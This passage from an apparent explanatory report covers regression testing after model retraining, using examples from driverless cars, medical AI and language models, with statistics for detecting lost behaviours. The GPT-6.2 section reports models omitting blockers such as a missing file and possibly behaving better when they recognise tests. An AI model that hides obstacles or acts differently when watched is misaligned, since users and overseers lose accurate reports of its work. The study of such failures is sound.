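Of the 56 changes to the seven tests with a tolerance, 41 adjusted the tolerance. The exception was T4, which took its range from a real drive with a high-precision GPS. Berglund and colleagues think this preparation saved work later, which is plausible, but T4 was also the newest of the eight tests. They write that engineers rarely changed T6, although their table lists ten changes to it.

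Frequently adjusting a test's tolerance can hide a regression. Suppose each of five retrained versions brakes 0.1 seconds later than the one before, and each time engineers treat the failed test as outdated and widen its tolerance. At 45 miles per hour, the fifth version travels about 10 meters farther before braking than the original did. To prevent this, Berglund and colleagues suggest that a tolerance should ideally mark an absolute limit of acceptable behavior, and that it's better to be too strict than too lenient. For emergency braking, that limit could be the last moment at which the car can brake and still stop in time.

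In one discussion, an employee suggested replacing fixed limits with statistical measures. The same discussion included a warning that "even if the network statistically improves, it can degrade in one particular sequence." Berglund and colleagues conclude that developers need both, with separate checks of critical situations alongside the averages.

Four of their ten recommendations are specific to machine learning: setting suitable tolerances, using property-based testing, running tests on consistent hardware and testing some components without the model. Consistent hardware matters because the same test can give different results on different processors. One test kept failing for some employees even after a colleague widened its tolerance, because they ran it on different hardware. The other six recommendations apply to any software and include naming the responsible team in each test,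 writing detailed failure messages and using a shared template for scenarios.

Engineers can test a component without the model by feeding it saved or hand-picked model outputs. This makes the results repeatable, but the test does not run the new model. If the saved outputs come from the old version, a braking test will keep passing even when the new version gives school buses much lower scores than the braking software was designed for. Engineers should replace saved outputs after a major retraining and keep some tests that run the whole system.

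The study covers a single company and did not measure whether the recommendations reduce the work or how many regressions the tests caught. Its clearest lesson is that retraining can make tests outdated even when no sensor has changed.

### Old recordings and a new format

Text tests are the easy ones to carry over, as long as developers saved the messages and who wrote each one. If they instead saved the formatted prompt with the old markers, or the token IDs, they first have to recover the original text. Developers also need to adjust any length limits set in tokens.

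Camera recordings are much harder to update. Suppose the suite contains a recording of a car approaching a stopped school bus at dusk with its red lights flashing, and the old version stopped correctly. The carmaker now switches to a camera with twice the resolution, mounted half a meter lower. A lamp that is 5 pixels wide in the old recording would be 10 pixels wide with the new camera at the same distance. The old camera also used a long exposure in the dim light, so the center of each lamp came out white instead of red. Engineers could convert the old recording, simulate the scene or make a new recording.

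Software can convert the old recording by enlarging the lamp from 5 to 10 pixels, but it cannot recover the true color of the white center. If it leaves the center white, the test may be harder than the real scene, and the new version may fail a case that it would handle on the road. If the software was trained on images where such lamps are usually red, it may fill in a clear red disk. That makes the test too easy, which is worse because the new version can pass it and still miss a real bus. The new camera's lower viewpoint adds another source of error, since a parked car might hide the stop arm and the software can only estimate what would be visible.

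The conversion error can be large. In Embacher and colleagues' experiment, training one detector on images re-rendered from their original viewpoint lowered its score by over 40%. The effect could be smaller or larger when re-rendered images are used for testing instead.

Engineers can also check the conversion software by running the bus recording through it with the old camera as the target, then showing the result to the old version. If the old version no longer stops, the conversion has damaged something important. However, this check won't reveal a conversion that makes the bus too easy to see.

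**Simulating the new camera.** Engineers can instead build the bus, street and evening sky in a simulator and calculate what the new camera would record. They can then vary the distance, the light and the position of the parked car. If they render each scene for both cameras, they can also count negative flips. A simulator also updates the view as the car moves, whereas a recording would still show the view from a car that stayed put even if the new version started driving past the bus.

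Errors in simulated tests come from the simulator's imperfect copy of the world and the camera. For example, the appearance of a flashing lamp against a dark sky depends on the camera's exposure control, lens glare and image processing. Berglund and colleagues report that simulated scenarios can lack realism, that people have to check them, and that their settings can be hard to understand. Changes to the simulation tools also created maintenance work at Zenseact.

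To check the simulation, engineers can recreate the original recording with a simulated old camera and run the old version on both. If it first detects the bus at 80 meters in the recording but at 110 meters in the simulation, the simulated bus is too easy to see, even though the car stops both times. The simulated new camera needs a separate check against real images, which could be as simple as photographing a school bus's lamps at dusk from several distances.

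Recording the case again avoids both kinds of error, but it takes the most time. Stopped school buses at dusk are rare in ordinary driving. In many places, school buses run at dusk only in winter, so a company that changes its cameras in spring might have to wait months.

A crew could stage the scene with a borrowed bus on a closed road. Dusk lasts roughly half an hour, so at three minutes per approach the crew could record about ten in an evening. Employees at Zenseact found real recordings more realistic than simulations but slow to collect, and noted that a human driver can struggle to reproduce the intended scenario. Staged scenes may also be too tidy, with an empty street and a bus parked perfectly straight. Comparing them with the few real encounters available can show what is missing.

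A new recording also doesn't show what the old version would have done, so if the new version fails, engineers can't tell whether it has lost a behavior that the old version had. Mounting the old camera next to the new one solves this, because each version can then run on its own camera's images of the same approach.

### Running both sensors side by side

Carrying both sensors for a period also lets engineers check converted tests directly. Von Stein and colleagues' PreFixer already depends on such paired recordings. For a regression suite, engineers would convert each old-camera recording, then run the new model version on both the result and the matching recording from the new camera. Suppose they do this for 200 stopped school buses and get these results.

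| | Passes on real recording | Fails on real recording |
|---|---|---|
| Passes on converted recording | 180 | 4 |
| Fails on converted recording | 10 | 6 |

Engineers need to compare the results case by case, because similar pass rates can make an inaccurate conversion look accurate. The new version passes 95% of the real recordings and 92% of the converted ones, but the converted tests caught only 6 of the 10 real failures, and 10 of the 16 failures they reported were false alarms. The pass rates are close because the missed failures and false alarms partly cancel out. Engineers can make the same table for simulated copies of the scenes.

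If only eight of the 200 buses were stopped at dusk, the table would provide little evidence about the bus in the example. A conversion can work well in daylight, when the lamps keep their color, and fail in the evening. So the company should send the cars with both cameras to the places and times that matter most for its rare slices, instead of relying on ordinary driving.

The three approaches work best together. Converting the whole suite takes little effort, and engineers can use the failures to decide where to look first. Simulation can then show whether a failure persists when the distance or the light changes. If a school bus test passes when it shouldn't, a child could die, so recording a real bus with the new camera is worth several evenings of work even if the converted test passes.

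This is easier when a company prepares before the change. It can save unprocessed images so that it can run new image-processing software on them later. It also has to begin the side-by-side period while it still has the old sensors and a working copy of the old version. Otherwise it may lack the recordings for a fair comparison, as in the Tesla case.

Developers can also measure how well the finished suite detects losses by planting some deliberately. For example, they can retrain a copy of the new model without any school bus examples, confirm that the copy handles school buses worse, and check whether the suite flags it. If they repeat this for 20 behaviors and the suite flags 14 of the copies, it has detected 70% of the planted losses. It will probably detect a smaller share of real regressions, because developers can only plant losses they have already thought of.

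### GPT-6.2 and its predecessor

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that the two new models scored about the same as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file.

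An overall alignment score or a test that grades only the finished work could easily hide this regression. If a user asks for a summary of five reports and one file is missing, a good summary of the other four may look complete. To catch the omission, a test has to remove a file and check whether the model mentions that it is missing. OpenAI's safety report, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), includes a test called "Blocker Deception", whose name suggests that it targets this behavior.

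OpenAI found that adding instructions to Codex, its programming agent, substantially reduced the omissions. This changes the prompt but not the weights, so customers who use the models without those instructions may still see the problem.

The system card's safety highlights, which Mowshowitz (2026) discusses in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, don't identify a change to the tokenizer, the prompt format or any other input as the cause. The comparison therefore belongs under (c), as evidence that a new version can lose a behavior while most of its scores stay the same. The highlights also mention regressions in jailbreak resistance. After finding them, OpenAI adjusted when both models refuse high-risk requests, which Mowshowitz considers a partial repair. A regression suite is meant to catch such losses, although the highlights don't specify which tests revealed these.

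Mowshowitz is less reassured by the unchanged scores. He expects such tests to become more misleading over time, and GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing tests than its predecessor did. If a new version behaves better only when it recognizes a test, the suite can show no change while behavior in real use gets worse. Tests that resemble real work should be harder to recognize. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI ran a simulation based on more than 54,000 tasks from its own employees' use of Codex. The model received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behavior as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

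### What regulators ask for after an update

UN Regulation 156 governs vehicle software updates in the European Union, Japan and other places that apply it, but not in the United States. A manufacturer must have a process for identifying which other systems an update could affect. It must also assess whether the update changes anything covered by the vehicle's official approval or any system needed for safe operation. For each update, it must document the purpose, the systems affected and confirmation that the update passed verification and validation. The regulation doesn't list the situations to test, so the manufacturer decides which ones, such as a school bus at dusk, to include in its regression suite.

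The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has guidance on planned changes to medical devices that use AI. A company can submit a plan with its device, and if the FDA authorizes the plan, the company can make the changes it describes without a new application for each one. The plan must describe the changes, how the company will retrain and test the model, and the benefits and risks. It also sets acceptance criteria in advance, and a change that does not meet them should not go ahead.

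Such a plan can cover some changes to the input, such as images from another manufacturer's scanner. The guidance also asks the company to compare the changed device with the unchanged one. For a mammography AI, that comparison could reveal cancers that only the old version flagged, if the company keeps both versions' results for each examination and the test set contains enough cancers from the new scanner.

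## How many tests it takes to notice a lost capability

A regression suite can include the right kind of test and still miss a loss because it has too few of them. Suppose a new version drives past 5% of the stopped school buses it should wait for. If engineers test it on 20 buses chosen at random, it passes every test with probability 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or 36%, so the suite shows at least one failure only 64% of the time. For a failure rate *p* and *n* independent tests,

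chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, the engineers need *n* = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − *p*) tests, where *p* is the failure rate. For a failure rate of 5%, *n* is 58.4, so they need 59 tests.

| Failure rate in the slice | Chance that 20 tests show a failure | Tests needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 99% | 14 |
| 5% | 64% | 59 |
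| 1% | 18% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2% | 2,995 |

### What a clean result rules out

The same formula works in reverse. If a new version passes all 300 tests in a slice, its failure rate could still be about 1%, because a version with that rate would pass all 300 about 5% of the time. Dividing 3 by the number of tests approximates this upper limit, since ln(0.05) is close to −3. *Missing data as data* credits this "rule of three" to Hanley and Lippman-Hand and gives the range from 0 to 3/*n* as a 95% confidence interval. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends the rule for samples larger than 30. If all 20 tests in a slice pass, the exact limit is 13.9% and the rule gives 15%.

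If the failure rate were at the 1% limit, a fleet that meets 1,000 stopped school buses a day would illegally pass about ten of them daily.

The usual formula for error bars fails when every test passes. It gives a pass rate *s* on *n* tests a margin of 1.96 × √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*), which is zero when *s* is 100%, even if there were only 20 tests. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends other methods for small test sets, such as the Wilson interval, which runs from 84% to 100% for 20 passes out of 20. The usual formula also slightly understates uncertainty in less extreme cases. In the paper's simulations with 100 questions, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time.

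### Comparing both versions on the same cases

Suppose developers run both versions on a slice of 200 cases. The old version gets 180 right and the new version gets 171, with 12 negative flips and 3 positive ones.

If developers treat the two scores as separate samples, the drop from 90% to 85.5% has a standard error of 3.3 points, and the p-value is about 0.17. Two equally good versions would differ by at least this much about 17% of the time, so the drop could easily be chance.

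McNemar's test uses only the 15 cases on which the versions disagree. If the versions are equally good, a flip is as likely to be positive as negative, like the toss of a fair coin. The probability of 12 or more negative flips out of 15 is

(455 + 105 + 15 + 1)/32,768 = 1.8%,

where the four numbers count the ways to get 12, 13, 14 and 15 negative flips. Counting equally lopsided results in the other direction doubles this to a p-value of about 0.035. Developers who are looking only for losses can use the one-sided value, 0.018.

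Pairing helps because some cases are hard for both versions and others are easy for both. An unusually hard set of cases lowers both scores, and comparing the versions case by case cancels that effect. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) calls this gain in precision "free" because it needs no additional tests.

Even when both versions of a model are tested on the same examples, a small test set often leaves it unclear whether performance changed. *BanglishDepYT* (2026) further trained a language model on in-domain text, then tested it on detecting signs of depression in 150 Bengali comments. The new version fixed 17 errors and introduced 9, raising accuracy from 77% to 82%, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.17).

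With many more cases, the test can detect very small losses. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) applied it to language models compressed to run more cheaply. On about 20,000 questions, the test detected a drop of 0.3 percentage points in one model's accuracy.

McNemar's test measures only the balance of flips, so with 12 negative and 12 positive flips it detects no difference. In Kübler and colleagues' experiments, two compressed versions of one model flipped on similar shares of the questions, 8.7% and 9.0%, but only the second had a clear drop in accuracy. They conclude that developers should judge models by the balance of flips. This is sensible for measuring average quality, but not for finding lost behaviors.

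Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, recommends stating how large a change the tests could have missed. The smallest change that a test at the 5% level detects 80% of the time is about 2.8 standard errors. For paired cases, the standard error is roughly √(flip rate/*n*), counting flips in both directions. If 10% of a slice's 200 cases flip, the smallest reliably detectable change is 6.3 points, and detecting a change half that size takes 800 cases. For Kaplan's set of 35 harmful requests, the smallest reliably detectable change was 11 to 23 points, so a model's refusal rate could have fallen by 10 points without a clear result.

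### False alarms across many slices

Testing many slices separately produces false alarms. If developers test 200 slices for losses at the 5% level, and the new version is no worse in any of them, the tests will still flag about 200 × 0.05 = 10 slices by chance. The exact McNemar test flags somewhat fewer, because flips come in whole numbers. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) calculates that even 20 independent tests have a 64% chance of producing at least one false alarm.

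The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% level by the number of tests. With 200 slices, a p-value has to be below 0.00025 to raise an alarm, which keeps the chance of even one false alarm at 5% or less. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no larger than its rank times 0.00025, and flags that slice and all those before it. On average, no more than 5% of the flagged slices are false alarms if the tests are independent or positively related.

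Both methods miss more real regressions. Suppose a slice has 200 cases, each with a 5% chance of a negative flip and no chance of a positive one.

| Method, for 200 slices | p-value needed | Negative flips needed | Chance of detecting the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.05 | 5 | 97% |
| Benjamini–Hochberg, if it flags 20 slices | 0.005 | 8 | 79% |
| Bonferroni | 0.00025 | 12 | 30% |

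More tests can make up for the stricter threshold. In an example from *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026), testing one suspected side effect takes 144 judgments at a threshold of 5% and 412 at 0.037%.

An approach that takes less testing is to test all slices without a correction, then retest the flagged ones on fresh cases. If the first round produces 10 false alarms, each has only about a one in 20 chance of being flagged again at the 5% level, while the loss in the table would be flagged in both rounds 95% of the time. This seems the better choice for safety behavior, since checking ten false alarms does far less harm than releasing a car that ignores school buses. However, fresh cases of rare situations are hard to find.

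Fresh cases also correct an overestimate. A slice that stands out among many probably looks worse than it is, because it stands out partly by chance. Kaplan chose the two types of question that had changed most clearly in a first experiment, then wrote new questions for the main experiment. On one type, the measured loss shrank from about 18 points to 12.

Developers can also create false alarms by choosing slices after seeing the results. If they notice three failures in snow and then define a snow slice, they have in effect tested every pattern they might have noticed. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends choosing the measures and cutoffs beforehand and reporting every comparison.

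Finding no significant harm is much easier than showing there is none. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (2026) compares a rule that blocks an update only when a slice shows clear harm with one that requires evidence that any loss in each slice is below a set margin. The second rule is safer, but it often rejects good updates when there are many slices. If a harmless update has a 90% chance of passing in each of 32 independent slices, it passes in all of them only 3% of the time.

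### Answers that change from run to run

Many language models choose their words partly at random, so the same version can pass a test once and fail it the next time. Suppose the old and new versions both pass each of 200 tests 90% of the time. If each version ran every test once, about 200 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18 tests would go from pass to fail (negative flips) and another 18 from fail to pass (positive flips), even though the versions have the same pass rate on every test.

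Turning off the random choice does not remove all of this noise. With it off, Kübler and colleagues ran the same model twice with the same command, and 1.3% of the scores flipped. Changing the hardware or the software that ran the model raised this to between 2.4% and 2.8%. Tiny rounding errors cause these flips because they can change one word and then everything after it.

Developers can measure the noise by running the old version twice on the same cases. If 5% of the answers flip between those two runs and 6% flip between the old version and the new one, the update has probably changed little. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) calculates how many cases such a comparison needs. When reruns alone flip 5% of the answers, it takes about 185 cases to detect a 5-point increase in that rate, and 477 to detect a 3-point increase.

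To find out whether a flip is real, developers can run both versions ten times on that case. If the old version passes all ten runs and the new one passes two, the difference is very unlikely to be chance (p = 0.0007). Nine passes against seven is no evidence of a change (p = 0.58). Smaller losses take more runs to detect. If the new version fails one time in five, ten runs would typically give ten passes against eight, which could easily be chance.

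*AgentAssay* (2026) therefore allows a third verdict. A test passes if the whole confidence interval for its pass rate is at or above a threshold, and fails if the whole interval is below it. Otherwise the result is inconclusive. In one example, the threshold is 85% and the interval starts at 78.9%, so the developers need more runs before they can decide.

Ordinary software has a similar problem with tests that pass and fail unpredictably. *On the Flakiness of LLM-Generated Tests* (2026) describes how the software company SAP looks for such tests with about 30 repeated runs. Thirty runs have a 96% chance of revealing a test that fails 10% of the time, but only a 26% chance of revealing one that fails 1% of the time.

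Repeated runs also make the comparison of averages more precise. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives typical figures for a set of 164 programming problems. With one answer per problem and no pairing, two models' scores must differ by 11 points to be significantly different. Pairing lowers this threshold to 8 points, and averaging over many answers as well lowers it to between 2 and 4.

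Miller is less optimistic about repetition. In his example, four answers per question halve the variance of a model's score, and no number of answers can reduce it by more than two thirds. But he considers a single model's score, and much of its variance comes from the choice of questions. Wang's comparisons are paired, which cancels much of that variance, so averaging can help more there. Repetition still can't replace varied tests, since 100 runs on one recording of a school bus provide no evidence about a bus in the rain.

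### Finding failures with fewer tests

Developers need fewer tests if they look where failures are most likely. Suppose the new version fails on 1% of the cases in a slice, and a predictor that takes little compute marks a tenth of the cases as suspicious. If the marked cases contain half of the failures, their failure rate is 5%, so 59 tests on them have a 95% chance of showing a failure. Random testing would need 299 tests for the same chance. Testing only marked cases can't reveal the other half of the failures, so developers should also test some unmarked cases.

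Active testing automates this kind of choice. A second model predicts how the tested model will do on each case, and a program uses the predictions to select the next test. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) found that this typically matched the accuracy of random testing with 20 to 40 fewer trials out of 100. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) reduces the computation enough to use the approach on large language models. Both methods are designed to estimate overall performance, so they may still run few tests on a tiny slice.

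Kübler and colleagues shrink the test set by removing cases that are unlikely to flip. They ran a model ten times on 12,032 questions with some randomness and found 5,604 on which its score never changed. Removing these cut the test set by nearly half but kept 86% to 89% of the flips that compression caused. This is riskier after retraining, because a lost behavior would be clearest on cases that the old version passed all ten times. A regression suite should keep those cases.

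In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate how often failures will occur among far more requests than they can test. For each test request, they measure the probability that the model produces the unwanted behavior, even if that probability is tiny. The highest probabilities grow predictably with the number of requests, so they could forecast failures for up to 1,000 times as many requests as they had tested. Before any test fails, such a forecast could show that a new version has become more likely to fail, but only if the test requests resemble real ones.

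### Miles in a staged release

Some failures are too rare for any test suite to catch, and developers may first see them in a staged release. Suppose a new version fails once every 100,000 miles on average. A 50,000-mile stage would have 0.5 failures on average, and the chance of seeing at least one is 1 − *e*<sup>−0.5</sup>, or 39%. With 300,000 miles, the chance is 1 − *e*<sup>−3</sup>, or 95%. But the 300,000-mile stage would also have three failures on average, so a staged release is a poor way to look for failures that could kill someone.

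Measuring death rates takes too many miles to be practical. Kalra and Paddock, in the RAND report *Driving to Safety*, calculate that driverless cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they are no deadlier than human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) shows that good evidence from other sources could reduce the required distance to 69 million miles in one example. Retraining weakens both the road-test evidence and the evidence from other sources, because the earlier miles were driven by the old version. *Certified Control* (2021) goes further and treats the statistical evidence as invalid as soon as the code changes.

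These calculations assume that every mile carries the same risk. Failures at stopped school buses can happen only when school buses are running, which is perhaps four hours a day on 180 days a year, or 8% of all hours. If the cars drive equally at all times, one failure per 100,000 miles over the year means one per 8,200 miles during those hours. A stage of 300,000 miles in July would have no chance of showing the problem, while 25,000 miles near schools when buses are running would have a 95% chance. In mid-September, most of Waymo's taxis received the release that led to the school bus recall. If it had gone out in June, a stage of several weeks could have ended before schools reopened.

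Tests of language models can also leave out the conditions under which a problem appears. Kaplan trained a model on medical advice, three quarters of it subtly harmful, and asked it questions about acquiring more resources or influence than its task needed. With step-by-step reasoning on, its rate of acceptable answers was 1.2 points lower than that of a copy trained on correct advice, which was within the noise. With reasoning off, the rate was 30 points lower. More tests with reasoning on would only have measured the 1.2-point difference more precisely.

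A single failure during a stage does not prove a regression, since the old version might have failed too. If the old version averages one failure per million miles, it has a 26% chance of at least one failure in 300,000 miles and a 4% chance of two or more. Each stage therefore needs a comparison group that keeps the old version over the same days. The comparison also helps when traffic or users change during the release, a problem that *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) raises for models retrained because their data had shifted.

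Engineers also tend to check the results repeatedly while a release is under way, and each check is another chance for a false alarm. Ten evenly spaced checks, each at the 5% level, raise the chance of at least one false alarm to about 19%. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) describes Netflix's solution, a test with stricter limits that remain valid however often engineers look. The test compares whole distributions as well as averages. Netflix counts it as a regression if a few viewers wait much longer than before for videos to start, even if the average wait is unchanged.

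### When the tests are not independent

All the calculations so far are too optimistic when tests resemble each other. If 60 school bus tests consist of three nearly identical clips of each of 20 approaches, they have about a 64% chance of revealing a 5% failure rate, the same as 20 tests. Miller found that the true standard error on one set of reading questions, which had several questions about each passage, was three times the usual estimate. At that ratio, 9,000 questions are about as informative as 1,000 independent ones. Kaplan asked each question in six wordings and treated all six as one unit in the statistics.

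Test suites also lose value as evidence when developers tune a model against them. If the developers trained the new version on 280 of the 300 cases in a slice, only the other 20 are a fair test, and passing all 20 shows only that the failure rate is at most 14%, rather than 1%.

The same thing can happen without training on the test cases. Suppose developers train ten candidate versions, each with a 5% failure rate in a slice, and release one that passes all 20 tests. Each candidate has a 36% chance of passing, so if their failures are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 99%. Developers can prevent this by keeping some cases back until they choose a version, and by replacing those cases after using the results to make changes.

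*On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) points out that assuming a constant failure rate and independent miles in road tests may not be valid when the software or the surroundings change. Driving ten thousand miles around the same few blocks covers far fewer situations than driving the same distance across a city.

### What to conclude from the flips in a slice

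The table assumes independent cases that developers have not tuned against, and its p-values are one-sided. A single negative flip can be enough to stop a release. For example, if the old version always stops for a certain school bus and the new one drives past it in every rerun, the new version has regressed, regardless of the slice's p-value.

| Result in the slice | What to conclude | What to do next |
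|---|---|---|
| No negative flips in 20 cases | The new version may still have lost up to 14% of such cases | Add cases before relying on the result |
| No negative flips in 300 cases | A loss of up to about 1% is still possible | Release in stages that include the right season, place and hour |
| Few flips, such as 3 negative and 2 positive | The balance could easily be chance (p = 0.5) | Rerun both versions on each flipped case to find real losses |
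| Many flips, mostly negative, such as 12 and 3 | The slice has probably got worse (p = 0.018), if developers chose it in advance | Hold the release; if it was one of many slices, retest on fresh cases |
| Many flips in both directions, such as 15 and 14 | The average is about the same, but individual behaviors may be gone | Compare with the old version's flips against itself, then examine the negative flips that persist |
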